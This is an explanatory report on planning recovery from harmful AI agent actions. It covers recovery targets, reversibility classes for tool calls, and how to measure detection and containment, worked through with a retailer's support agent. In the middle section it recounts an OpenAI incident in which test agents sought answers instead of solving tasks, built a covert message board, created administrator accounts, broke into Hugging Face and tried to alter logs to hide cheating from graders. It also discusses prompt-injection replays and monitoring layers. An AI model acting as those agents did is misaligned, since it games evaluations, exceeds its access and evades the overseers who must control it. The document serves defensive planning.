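The problem is mostly with how planners usually measure disruption. ISO 22301 defines the term broadly enough to include any unplanned, negative deviation from the expected delivery of products and services, which covers sending parcels to wrong addresses. NIST's contingency guide has planners consider integrity and confidentiality too, but it bases the analysis on how badly the organization needs the system to be available. The guide defines the RTO as the longest time that a resource can remain unavailable before the impact becomes unacceptable. An RTO in that sense doesn't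 apply if the retailer's database never goes down.

The time limit for correcting wrong data can also differ from the limit for an outage. The retailer's warehouse holds an order for five hours after any change to its record, to give customers time to change their minds. If the agent enters a wrong address, the retailer has those five hours to correct it before the parcel can leave.

| Time since onset | If the support system is down | If the system is up but the agent is entering wrong addresses |
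|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Customers wait for replies | Customers may notice nothing |
| 5 hours | Complaints build up | The first parcels leave for wrong addresses |
| 8 hours | Some parcels go to addresses that customers tried to change | Many more parcels have left, some of them to strangers |
| 24 hours | Customers reverse payments and some leave for good | Strangers have received other people's purchases |

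The managers can accept a day's outage, but they aren't willing to send parcels to strangers. Their maximum tolerable period for wrong addresses is therefore five hours, even though customers notice an outage much sooner than a wrong address. A single target for "the support system" would hide this difference.

An organization can spend heavily on a very short RTO for outages and still have no clean copy of its data after an agent's mistake. In NIST's examples, a system with low availability needs gets tape backups, while a critical one gets mirrored systems, which maintain a second copy in real time. A mirror protects well against a fire, but if the agent overwrites an address, the mirror copies the wrong address almost immediately. The older tape would be more useful because it still has the right address.

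The RPO also needs more care when an agent damages records unnoticed, because customers and staff keep making legitimate changes after the damage begins. In an outage, normal work largely stops at the moment of failure, so planners can count back from there to the last good backup. Suppose that 240 minutes after an agent began damaging records, the retailer restores a backup from just before the damage started. This would remove the wrong edits but could also erase nearly four hours of legitimate work, while the RPO allows a loss of only five minutes. To meet its RPO, the retailer has to recover that work separately.

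Backups taken after onset may also contain the damage. If the retailer keeps only 24 hours of backups and takes 30 hours to notice the damage, every remaining backup was made after onset. The retailer should therefore keep backups for longer than the longest plausible detection time, which a short RPO does not ensure.

A recovery plan for agents has to put containment before restoration because, unlike a fire that has been put out, an agent may still be causing harm. Moving operations to a second site won't help if the agent's credentials work there too.

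Most of the impact analysis carries over. Managers still have to ask what depends on an activity, how the harm grows and when it becomes unacceptable, but they need to ask separately for a service that has stopped and for one that is producing wrong results.

### Targets for the retailer's support agent

The first wrongly addressed parcels would leave 300 minutes after onset. The retailer needs an hour before then to replace shipping labels and recheck the held orders, so it sets a target of 240 minutes from onset for correct records. It divides the time as follows:

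| Stage | Time allowed | Minutes after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the harm | 12 minutes | 0 to 12 |
| Contain the agent | 3 minutes | 12 to 15 |
| Restore and verify the records | 225 minutes | 15 to 240 |

When the clock starts matters as much as how long the target is. If the 240 minutes began when someone opened an incident report, the retailer could take two days to notice the problem, long after the parcels had gone, and still meet its target. Counting from the onset of the problem is better because it includes the time taken to detect it, although the retailer may only be able to establish the onset afterward, from its logs.

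Most of the allotted time goes to restoration because staff have to find the wrong edits, recover the right values and preserve later work. Containment gets only three minutes, which is realistic if the person on duty can revoke the agent's access in one step, but not if a manager has to approve it first. That leaves 12 minutes for detection, so it can't rely on customer complaints, which may not come until the parcels are delivered.

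The stages' times add up, but late detection also leaves staff with more records to correct and less time to correct them. In the worst case, every edit is wrong and the agent would have spoiled 600 records by minute 15. Staff would then have to correct about 2.7 a minute to finish on time. If detection took an hour and containment still took three minutes, there would be 2,520 wrong records and only 177 minutes left, so staff would have to correct more than 14 a minute. The retailer therefore shouldn't count on a fast restoration to make up for late detection.

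The retailer also needs a definition of "correct" that someone can check. One workable definition is that every address on an open order matches the customer's last genuine instruction, including any given after onset. An agent's report that it has fixed the records isn't enough, and neither is a database that loads without errors.

If restoration runs late, the retailer can stop dispatch. This keeps wrongly addressed parcels from leaving, but it delays every other customer's order too. The retailer is deliberately choosing an outage over wrong results, a judgment similar to the one CPMI and IOSCO ask market infrastructures to make. The managers should decide in advance how long dispatch can stay closed and who can close it, since there may be little time to discuss this at minute 230.

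The 240-minute target covers only the records. During the 15 minutes before containment, the agent could also issue 75 wrong refunds, worth $4,500, and send 150 wrong emails. Correcting the records won't recover the money or unsend the emails. For these actions, the retailer needs limits on amounts as well as times, such as a maximum total for wrong refunds. UK impact tolerances already allow for measures of this kind. If $4,500 is too much, the retailer has to shorten the 15 minutes or slow the agent's refunds, because restoring the records faster wouldn't reduce the loss.

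## Sorting agent actions by whether they can be undone

The retailer's support agent only edits records, issues refunds and sends emails, but many agents have dozens of tools. Operators need to know beforehand which of the tools' effects can be undone.

To find out, the operator can list every tool the agent can call and answer the same questions about each one:

- What does a call change, including in other systems that react to it?
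- Who can put it back, and do they need anyone else's help?
- How long does that remain possible?
- Who may already have seen the change or acted on it?

Each of the support agent's address edits changes one field in the customer database, which the warehouse later uses to print a shipping label. The engineer on duty can restore the old address without help if the database has kept it. The database may keep old values for 30 days, but in practice the engineer has only five hours, because the parcel can leave after that. The customer may also have noticed the wrong address on their account page.

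Effects on other systems are the easiest to overlook. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, not only by the command that performs it. Reverting a file in a code repository takes one command, but it doesn't recall a release that people have already copied. When an agent works across several web applications, one application may offer an undo button after another has already sent a message. An airline's agent can easily correct a shopping cart, but mistakenly buying a nonrefundable ticket may call for compensation.

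Operators will often have to work this out for themselves. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, and found that 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools while only two clearly described recovery. (Some of the products may have recovery features that their makers haven't documented publicly.)

### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

*Can You Undo It?*, a November 2026 study by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, sorts tool calls into five Reversibility Classes and suggests how freely an agent should be able to act in each.

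| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access, credentials and availability also belong here | Ask every time |
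| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorization |

R1 has the strictest requirements. Exact restoration is possible only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy saved before the call.
- The *principal*, meaning the actor whose powers the operator is assessing, can already write that state back without another person's help.
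- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might contain the old value, but the log doesn't let anyone restore it. Similarly, a backup survived the PocketOS deletion, but Crane could not load it without Railway's staff, so the deletion was R3 for Crane.

When deciding whether to let an agent act, it makes sense to consider whether the agent itself could undo the action. But containment takes away the agent's access, so for recovery planning the operator should also record whether the engineer on duty, or a restore program that the agent doesn't control, could undo it.

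A call gets the class of its worst effect, and a tool that the classifier doesn't recognize counts as R4. Operators can lower a class if they document why. For example, their software might save a copy of a private file before each edit, and the lower class would then apply only after the software has confirmed the copy. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

The classes also assume that a call does what it requests, which may differ from what the agent meant. At the Mythic Society, the agent's task was to clear cache folders, but its command called for a much larger deletion. A label based on the task would have missed this, so the classifier has to read the command itself.

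### Six common actions

Applying the classes takes some judgment. These are reasonable starting points for six actions:

| Action | Class | Reason | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private file | R1 | A version history holds the old text, and the principal can write it back | R4 if no copy exists |
| Editing a customer's address | R1 | The database keeps the old address, and nothing has shipped | R3 or R4 once a parcel has left |
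| Issuing a $60 refund | R2 | The retailer can charge the customer again at a known cost | R3 if getting the money back depends on persuading the customer |
| Giving someone access to a folder | R3 | Access changes belong in R3 even when revoking them is easy | R4 if the person has read confidential files |
| Emailing a customer | R4 | The message has reached an outsider | R1 while it is still in a queue that the principal controls |
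| Sending customer data to an outsider | R4 | Nobody can make the recipient forget it | Nothing, once it has arrived |

The access change is classified strictly because, although an administrator can remove a permission in seconds, removing it has no effect on files that the person copied in the meantime. The operator may not know whether any were copied.

The email's class is more debatable. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes (idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible) and call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. Each view fits some emails. A correction probably fixes the problem if the agent told a customer that a shop opens at nine when it opens at ten, but it leaves most of the harm in place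 if the agent sent one customer's bill to another.

For measuring recovery, R4 is the better default because it helps the operator remember to count the email as residue until someone has checked its contents. The retailer should still send the correction. The drawback is that R4 becomes crowded, with harmless thank-you notes in the same class as leaked medical records.

Severity is worth recording separately from reversibility, partly because a reversible action can still do serious harm. Deleting a database may close a business for two days even if someone later restores it exactly. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of hijacked agents from L0, no harmful effect, to L6. A completed action that affects only the user is L2 if it is reversible and L3 if it is not. An effect that reaches another party is L4, and giving someone new access or other powers is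 L5. On this scale, the irreversible loss of a user's own file ranks below a calendar invitation sent to an attacker.

The classes also help after something has gone wrong. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its graphical interface, describes a rollback window that previews the steps it will restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. Whoever approves the rollback then knows roughly what it will leave behind.

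Zhai and colleagues also propose summarizing a task by its *reversibility ratio*, $\rho$, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They infer that if an agent takes $n$ actions, at least $(1-\rho)n$ will be hard or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The retailer's agent has three tools that change things, and only record editing is reversible, so the ratio is one third. The formula predicts that at least 37 of the 55 actions the agent takes each minute will be hard or impossible to undo, but only 15 are (five refunds and ten emails). Calculating the ratio from calls instead of tools is more useful, and gives 40 in 55, or 73%.

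### What the registry's numbers mean

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They put 333 (62%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21%) in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4 and only 15% are in R1.

This doesn't mean that 57% of the changes agents make are irreversible. The registry counts each tool once, however often agents call it, and the basic label reflects the broadest effect the tool can have. A tool that can run any database command gets a high class even if an agent mostly uses it for small corrections. (Additional rules lower the class for particular inputs, but they cover only 40 tools.)

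Waghmare and Sufi then checked the labels in several ways, but none of the checks produced an accuracy rate. Calculating accuracy requires a set of right answers that doesn't depend on the labels. To get one, someone would have to run each tool, try to undo its effect and compare the states before and after. The study did this for only a few file, Git, database and browser tools. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show that the software works as designed without testing whether the design is right.

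#### Comparison with developers' hints

Waghmare and Sufi first compared the registry with the hints that developers attach to their own tools. They translated the hints into classes: R0 for read-only tools, R4 for other tools that deal with outside parties, R3 for remaining tools whose changes the developer had marked as destructive, and R1 for the rest. They could do this for 481 tools, and the resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of them, about a quarter.

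No combination of hints translates to R2, so the hints could not match the class of any of the 13 R2 tools in the comparison. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of the 118 tools, and blank fields may explain part of that. If a developer leaves every hint blank, software following the Model Context Protocol assumes that the tool makes destructive changes and interacts with external entities, so even a harmless search tool would be classed as R4.

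The 33 tools with a lower class under the hints than in the registry deserve more attention. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the hints could have acted without asking when the registry required approval. The developer had marked ten of these as read-only, while the registry had put them in R4. For another 41 tools, the hints would have required approval and the registry would not. Either the hints or the registry could be wrong in any of these cases, since the registry labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

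Hints also depend on the developer's honesty. A malicious developer could mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, so under the protocol, software should not trust hints unless they come from a trusted server. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system at Amazon, which determines how reversible a tool is from the kinds of effect its code can have. Developers may declare a tool less reversible than the system determines, but if they declare it more reversible, the system will not start.

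This prevents exaggerated claims about individual tools, although people still had to decide how reversible each kind of effect is. L3M has a useful category between reversible and irreversible, for effects where the system can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the change. It also lets agents take some irreversible actions without review, such as sending code to an outside repository that a person approved in advance, so the lack of a review step doesn't mean an action can be undone.

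#### Review by one person

For the second check, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and classified 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Sufi's class matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six.

These ratings don't show that half the labels are incorrect. Sufi, a coauthor of the study, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, and some of the proposals contained errors. One put a browser search tool in R0 even though the tool could write its results to a file. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and these turned out to be the most disputed. With the registry's mix of classes, the same ratings would imply agreement on about 74% of tools.

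The registry and the review disagreed mostly about the three middle classes. Their ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had put in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the middle classes. Of the 31 tools that the registry considered exactly restorable, the review kept one in that class. It's fairly easy to agree that reading a file has no effect and that publishing one is irreversible. The middle classes are harder to rate, and an operator planning for recovery depends on them the most.

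Reviewers can classify the same action differently because it is unclear who counts as an observer. If a change incidentally triggers a notification, the registry's convention is to ignore the notification and ask whether anyone can restore the underlying state. A reviewer who applied the no-outside-observers condition literally would choose a higher class. Reviewers can also disagree about who is able to carry out the recovery and whether to account for the chance that it fails. An operator can settle these questions in writing before labeling its own tools, then have two people label the tools separately to check whether the instructions are clear enough.

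### Replaying recorded attacks

A tool's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Searching a mailbox changes nothing, and visiting a web page usually doesn't either, but an agent that does both can leak a private message by putting its text in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved all of the call's destinations.

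Waghmare and Sufi applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs from two sets of tests. AgentDojo hides attackers' instructions in material that an agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29. A simpler rule that requires approval before every call that changes something would have done so in 18.

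In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule's 1,895. However, all 11 extra cases the guard covered depend on one modeling decision, to count web visits as a possible way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18 of 29.

The 29 of 29 figure is not a 100% success rate at stopping attacks, because it leaves out the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi couldn't tie to a specific action. A rule that asked for approval before every call would also have scored 29 of 29, but it would have made 8,761 requests in the runs without an attack. The runs were recordings made with a single older model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so nobody was there to approve or refuse anything, and a tired user might have approved the leak along with everything else.

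The replay also provides more evidence about prevention than about recovery. It indicates that the classes can help decide when an agent should stop and ask, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have repaired the harm afterward.

### One action in several classes

An agent that closes a browser tab may destroy a half-written message. The registry puts this action in R3. To see whether a single label was justified, Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages in three browsers, closed the tabs and tried to get the drafts back. These were the results of reopening the closed tab:

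| Test page | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, page saves nothing | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, page saves only the first edit | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, page saves nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Closing the tab could reasonably be classed as R1 if the page saves every change. With the rich-text editor, it looks more like R4 unless someone knows another way to recover the draft. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but restarting the whole browser did not.

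The experiment was small, with two drafts per condition and one repetition. Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the results shouldn't be used to rank the browsers. An empty box also doesn't prove that the text is gone forever. But a few cases are enough to refute a universal label, because the same action passed the test for R1 in some and failed it in others.

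Whether deleting a file can be undone also depends on the deployment. Owiredu-Ashley counts it as irreversible because the simulated cloud drive in AgentDojo has no way to restore files. On a drive with a recycle bin that the principal can use, it would often be R1. An operator can use a published registry as a first draft, but should test the labels that matter most in its own deployment and repeat the tests when the software changes.

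### Searching for a way back

A label indicates whether recovery should be possible but not how to do it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, before an agent makes a call, looks for a specific sequence of steps to reverse it. People first write down how each tool's effects relate to other tools. A tool may have an exact inverse, be reversible while some condition holds, have a partial remedy that involves a loss, use something up permanently, or have an effect outside the system.

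Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores $w$, the confidence that the people writing the rules have in it, and so does a conditional one if its condition currently holds. A partial remedy scores $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ represents the loss. The last two kinds of effect score zero. The score of the whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step $u$:

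$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

Suppose an agent plans to change an address and upgrade a delivery. The address change has an exact inverse, so it scores 1. The agent can cancel the upgrade for a fee. If the confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the cancellation scores 0.855, and so does the pair. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so both changes can go ahead. If the agent also plans to email the customer, the combined score drops to zero and POLAR blocks the whole set.

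Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six scored lower. POLAR often refused to process returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, although customers can have good reasons to ask for them.

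Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In one test, Kang and colleagues switched off every relation except exact inverses. The airline rules contained no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the gain was about the same (0.087, against 0.080 for the full system). Weaker models may simply do better on these tasks when something stops them from changing bookings. The scores measure whether the agent completed its task properly, which Kang and colleagues say is not a direct measure of prevented harm.

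POLAR's more promising output for recovery is its sequence of undo steps. An engineer can try these steps on a copy of the system, but has to take a class of R1 on trust. POLAR doesn't run this test, so its sequences are still hypotheses about how to recover. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two approaches could work together, with declared classes for most tools and a search for the others, but nobody has tested the combination.

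### How scale and sequence change a class

POLAR's weakest-step rule gives one reversible edit the same score as 10,000 of them. Owiredu-Ashley's scale has a similar gap. Its top level is for sequences in which each harmful action is worse than the last, so 10,000 equally minor edits would stay at L2.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) described a version of this problem before language-model agents existed. The paper is about discouraging software agents from doing needless damage while they learn a task. If an agent is simply penalized when it can no longer return to the earlier state, it gets the maximum penalty for breaking one of 100 vases and has no reason to spare the other 99.

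Their alternative measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s';s) - R(s_t;s),\ 0\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all possible states, $s_t$ is the current state, and $s'$ is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. $R(x;y)$ measures how reachable $y$ is from $x$, on a scale of 0 (never) to 1 (always). With three vases, each intact or broken, there are eight possible states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. The simple approach would give a penalty of 1 in all three cases.

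In another version of the measure, a state also counts as less reachable if getting there takes more steps. A long repair then counts as a partial loss even if it eventually succeeds, which is very close to what an operator cares about. The formula isn't practical for a company, because nobody can list every possible state of its systems. Krakovna and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds. But an operator can do a rougher calculation by comparing the number of edits with its capacity to repair them.

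Suppose that an agent makes $r$ wrong edits a minute, staff can correct $c$ a minute, and the records have to be right within $T$ minutes of onset. If someone contains the agent after $x$ minutes, staff have $rx$ edits to correct in the remaining $T-x$ minutes. They can finish on time only if

$$x \le \frac{cT}{r+c}$$

At the retailer, the agent makes 40 edits a minute and the target is 240 minutes. Staff who can correct three records a minute will finish on time only if the agent is contained within about 17 minutes, by which time about 670 records are wrong. After that, each edit is still R1 on its own, but the batch as a whole can no longer be restored in time. If a script could correct 200 records a minute, the limit would be 200 minutes and 8,000 records.

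The retailer can record in its list of tools that editing an address, with manual correction, is R1 for up to about 670 unchecked edits and R3 beyond that. It should set the actual limit somewhat lower, since staff may be slower than planned and some records will take longer to correct.

The order of actions also matters. While the database keeps old values, overwriting an address is R1. If the agent turns off that history and then overwrites another address, the second edit may be R4, even though the two calls look identical. Someone could turn the history back on in a moment, but that would not restore the values lost in between. The retailer should therefore classify any tool that can change backups, version histories or retention periods by the worst outcome it makes possible for later actions.

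## Measuring the time to detect and to contain

The retailer has given itself 12 minutes to detect a harmful action by its support agent and three more to contain it. To check whether it meets those limits, it has to establish the times of onset, detection and containment.

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how hard that can be. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and some of them looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They used Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages, as a message board and a route to the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack.

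OpenAI's technical report on the incident has a timeline that gives most events to the minute. An alert on 19 July set off the company's main response, but the time to detect depends on where the clock starts:

| Possible onset | Date | Time until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first write a file to an outside platform | 26 May | 54 days |
| Agents create administrator accounts in Artifactory | 26 June | 23 days |
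| Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 8 days |

The time in each row is for a different harm. Eight days is the fairest figure for the damage to Hugging Face's servers, while 23 days better describes OpenAI's loss of control over its own system. A published detection time means little unless the harm it refers to is also stated.

### Finding the onset in the logs

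The agent's own record isn't reliable evidence of when the harm began. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The retailer can get similar protection by having the database, the payment provider and the mail server record every change themselves, then copying those records to an account the agent has no credentials for.

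Each log entry should give the time the agent made the request and the time the request took effect, since the onset is when it took effect. The log should also include refused requests, which did no damage but can show that the agent was misbehaving before any harmful request succeeded.

Logs can also fail when nobody is tampering with them. *Revoco* is a small open-source project for undoing agents' actions. Its database rejects attempts to change or delete log entries. Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. But if the last ten entries vanish, the remaining ones still match. Regularly sending the latest fingerprint to a separate system would reveal the gap. If software writes to two records in turn, a crash between the writes can leave an action in one record but not the other. *Revoco* prevents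 this by writing both in a single transaction, which either succeeds completely or has no effect.

With a reliable log, an engineer can work backward from the first wrong record anyone noticed to the earliest one. Sometimes this gives only a range. If the last clean check was at 09:50, the earliest wrong edit still visible is from 10:00, and someone read the alert at 10:12, then detection took between 12 and 22 minutes, and the cautious figure to report is 22.

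### When a case counts as detected

Suppose the retailer's monitoring software raises an alert nine minutes after onset. The engineer on duty reads it at minute 12. By minute 25 she has compared the edits with customers' messages and is sure that the edits are wrong.

The time to detect is therefore 12 minutes, or nine if the software can suspend the agent by itself. Ending the measurement at minute 25 would encourage people to wait for certainty, and the agent could make another 520 edits while the engineer checked. Recording all three times is still useful because a long delay before anyone reads an alert suggests a staffing problem, while a long delay before confirmation suggests that the alert didn't contain enough evidence.

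OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a sensible time limit for investigating an alarm. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show that the alarm is false within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

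Thirty minutes would be too long for the retailer. OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system shows concerning activity, so an agent could continue for an hour if both periods ran in full. In that hour, the retailer's agent could make 2,400 edits, send 600 emails and issue $18,000 in refunds. Pausing it early would do little harm, because at first customers would only wait longer for replies. OpenAI's figures are goals, not measured delays, and they leave out the time between onset and the first sign of trouble in the monitoring system.

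People can see an agent's activity without realizing that it is harmful. According to Jackson and Ford, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 5 July, responders repairing an Artifactory outage noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company acknowledging that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An organization should therefore record the time of the first signal separately from the time of detection. In this case, someone had seen a sign of the problem about seven weeks before the main response, and a faster alert alone would not have prevented that delay.

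Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the incident on 16 July and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI asked about them on 20 July. But Hugging Face could not switch off OpenAI's agents. When the victim and the agent's operator are different organizations, each has its own time to detect, and until the operator finds out, the victim can only protect its own systems.

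### Four ways to notice harm

An operator can look for harm in the agent's actions, in the data those actions change, or in people's reports, and these methods have quite different weaknesses.

| Method | Speed | Coverage | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to the action log | Seconds | Harm that someone anticipated | Few if the rules are narrow |
| A model that reviews the agent's activity | Seconds to minutes | Broader, including some unfamiliar harm | Depend on how suspicious the operator makes it |
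| Checks on the resulting state | Until the next check | Errors in the data checked, whatever caused them | Few if the right value is known |
| User complaints | Minutes to weeks | Harm that people notice and report | Many complaints have other causes |

A rule might raise an alert when the agent changes the address of a customer who hasn't written in. Such rules are fast and easy to explain, but small mistakes can ruin them. One rule in *Revoco*'s scanner was meant to catch instructions to reveal passwords or other secrets. A misplaced grouping made it match the word "reveal" anywhere, and it fired on 37 harmless samples and 19 attacks. After the developer fixed this rule and another, the scanner caught 48% of hidden hostile instructions without flagging any legitimate material.

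A model can also catch harm that doesn't match a rule, but running it on everything is expensive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Cheap probes inspect the agent's internal activations on every token (a word or part of one) and pass only possible problems to the expensive layers, where a model reviews the activity, followed by automated investigators and people. Even so, OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

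"Coverage" can also mean either the share of activity that is monitored or the share of harmful actions that the monitors detect. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools and involved models at least as capable as its Sol model. That is coverage in the first sense, and the monitors could still detect only a small share of harmful actions even if all activity is monitored.

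OpenAI's technical report adds that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, and a day's warning would have been very useful. But OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it made that assessment, so the assessment is weaker evidence of how early the system would catch the next incident.

State checks test whether the data is right, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. The retailer could compare every changed address with the customer's last message. If the check runs every eight minutes and takes one minute, an error triggers an alert within nine minutes, which leaves three minutes for someone to read it. The same check would miss a leak of customer data, because copying a record doesn't change it.

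Few developers publicly describe this kind of independent check. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 papers and documents and found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, but of validators independent of the agent in only four.

Complaints are a slow way to detect wrong addresses, since customers may not notice until a parcel fails to arrive. But they can reveal problems that nobody thought to check for, and the operator doesn't have to wait for a formal complaint. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown misbehavior from how users respond to an AI system. At the retailer, a similar search could find a customer's reply of "that's not my order" long before anyone files a ticket.

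#### The cost of false alarms

The support agent takes 55 actions a minute, or 79,200 a day if it runs around the clock. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would raise about 79 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than six and a half hours. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. A person who has dismissed 78 alarms will probably read the 79th less carefully, so a more sensitive monitor can raise alerts sooner but make people slower to take them seriously.

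The retailer can page the engineer only for the actions that matter most. Partnership on AI recommends stronger detection where the stakes are high, actions are irreversible or the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools. The retailer might page the engineer about an unusual refund but leave an odd change to a customer's marketing preferences for a daily review.

### Testing detection with seeded faults

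Real incidents can't show how often monitoring fails, because nobody knows how many harmful actions went unnoticed. Leaving those actions out also makes average detection times look too short. Evaluators can instead test monitoring with *seeded faults*, errors that they introduce on purpose. If they introduce 50 and the monitors find 40, coverage is 80% for those faults.

The retailer could create test customers whose emails go to its own mailbox and whose payments use a test account. Evaluators would then send wrong edits, refunds and emails through the same tools the agent uses. They would hide the list of faults from the monitors and the person on duty, and spread the tests over nights and weekends. The evaluators would know exactly when each fault started.

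Here are some made-up results:

| Seeded fault | Number | Detected at all | Detected within 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Wrong refund | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Another customer's bill sent by email | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 34 |

The monitors caught 80% of the faults overall but missed seven of the ten leaked bills, which is a serious weakness. Only 68% of the faults met the retailer's time limit. The test should also vary how fast the faults occur. A rule that fires after 20 wrong edits would take half a minute to fire if the agent got every address wrong, but 50 minutes if it got only one in a hundred wrong.

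A good test also includes harmless activity. *Revoco* pairs every harmful technique with a harmless task that uses the same tools, so a monitor can't score well by flagging every payment. But handwritten harmless tasks are not enough. When *Revoco*'s developer first added tasks that AI models had carried out in another project, the false-alarm rate was 16.2%. The handwritten tasks had missed the cause because the developer had made the same wrong assumptions about tools in both the software and its tests. For the retailer, a week of ordinary customer requests would be a better source of harmless tasks.

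Labels borrowed from another test can also be misleading. *Revoco* tested its scanner for hidden instructions on examples from ATBench, a collection of recorded agent runs. Of the 127 runs that contained such instructions, ATBench had labeled 84 "safe" because the agent resisted them. Although that label is right for judging the agent, it is wrong for judging the scanner, which should flag the instructions even when the agent resists them.

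*Revoco* also cites ADR-Bench, a test from Uber with 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, on which Uber reported detecting 67% of the malicious tasks with no false alarms. The result is useful because the tasks came from real company systems. Still, zero false alarms in 260 tasks is compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 1%, which could mean many false alarms a day in a busy deployment.

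Seeded faults only measure detection of the kinds of harm that evaluators think to include. OpenAI combines tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks with audits of current internal traffic, which is a good way to address this limitation. The retailer could do the same on a small scale by having someone carefully review 200 randomly chosen actions each week and adding any new kind of error to the next set of faults.

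### Containing an agent and everything it started

Once someone knows of the harm, closing the program that runs the agent is usually the quickest step. This stops the agent from planning further actions, but the agent's credentials still work, and a scheduler may start it again.

Responders therefore have to revoke the credentials as well. In an abstract for NIST's workshop on AI incidents, listed in *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that agents have to be contained by limiting what they are authorized to do, not by isolating network segments. Disconnecting the computer, the usual response to an infection, may do little against an agent that works through online services, because a copy elsewhere can use the same credentials.

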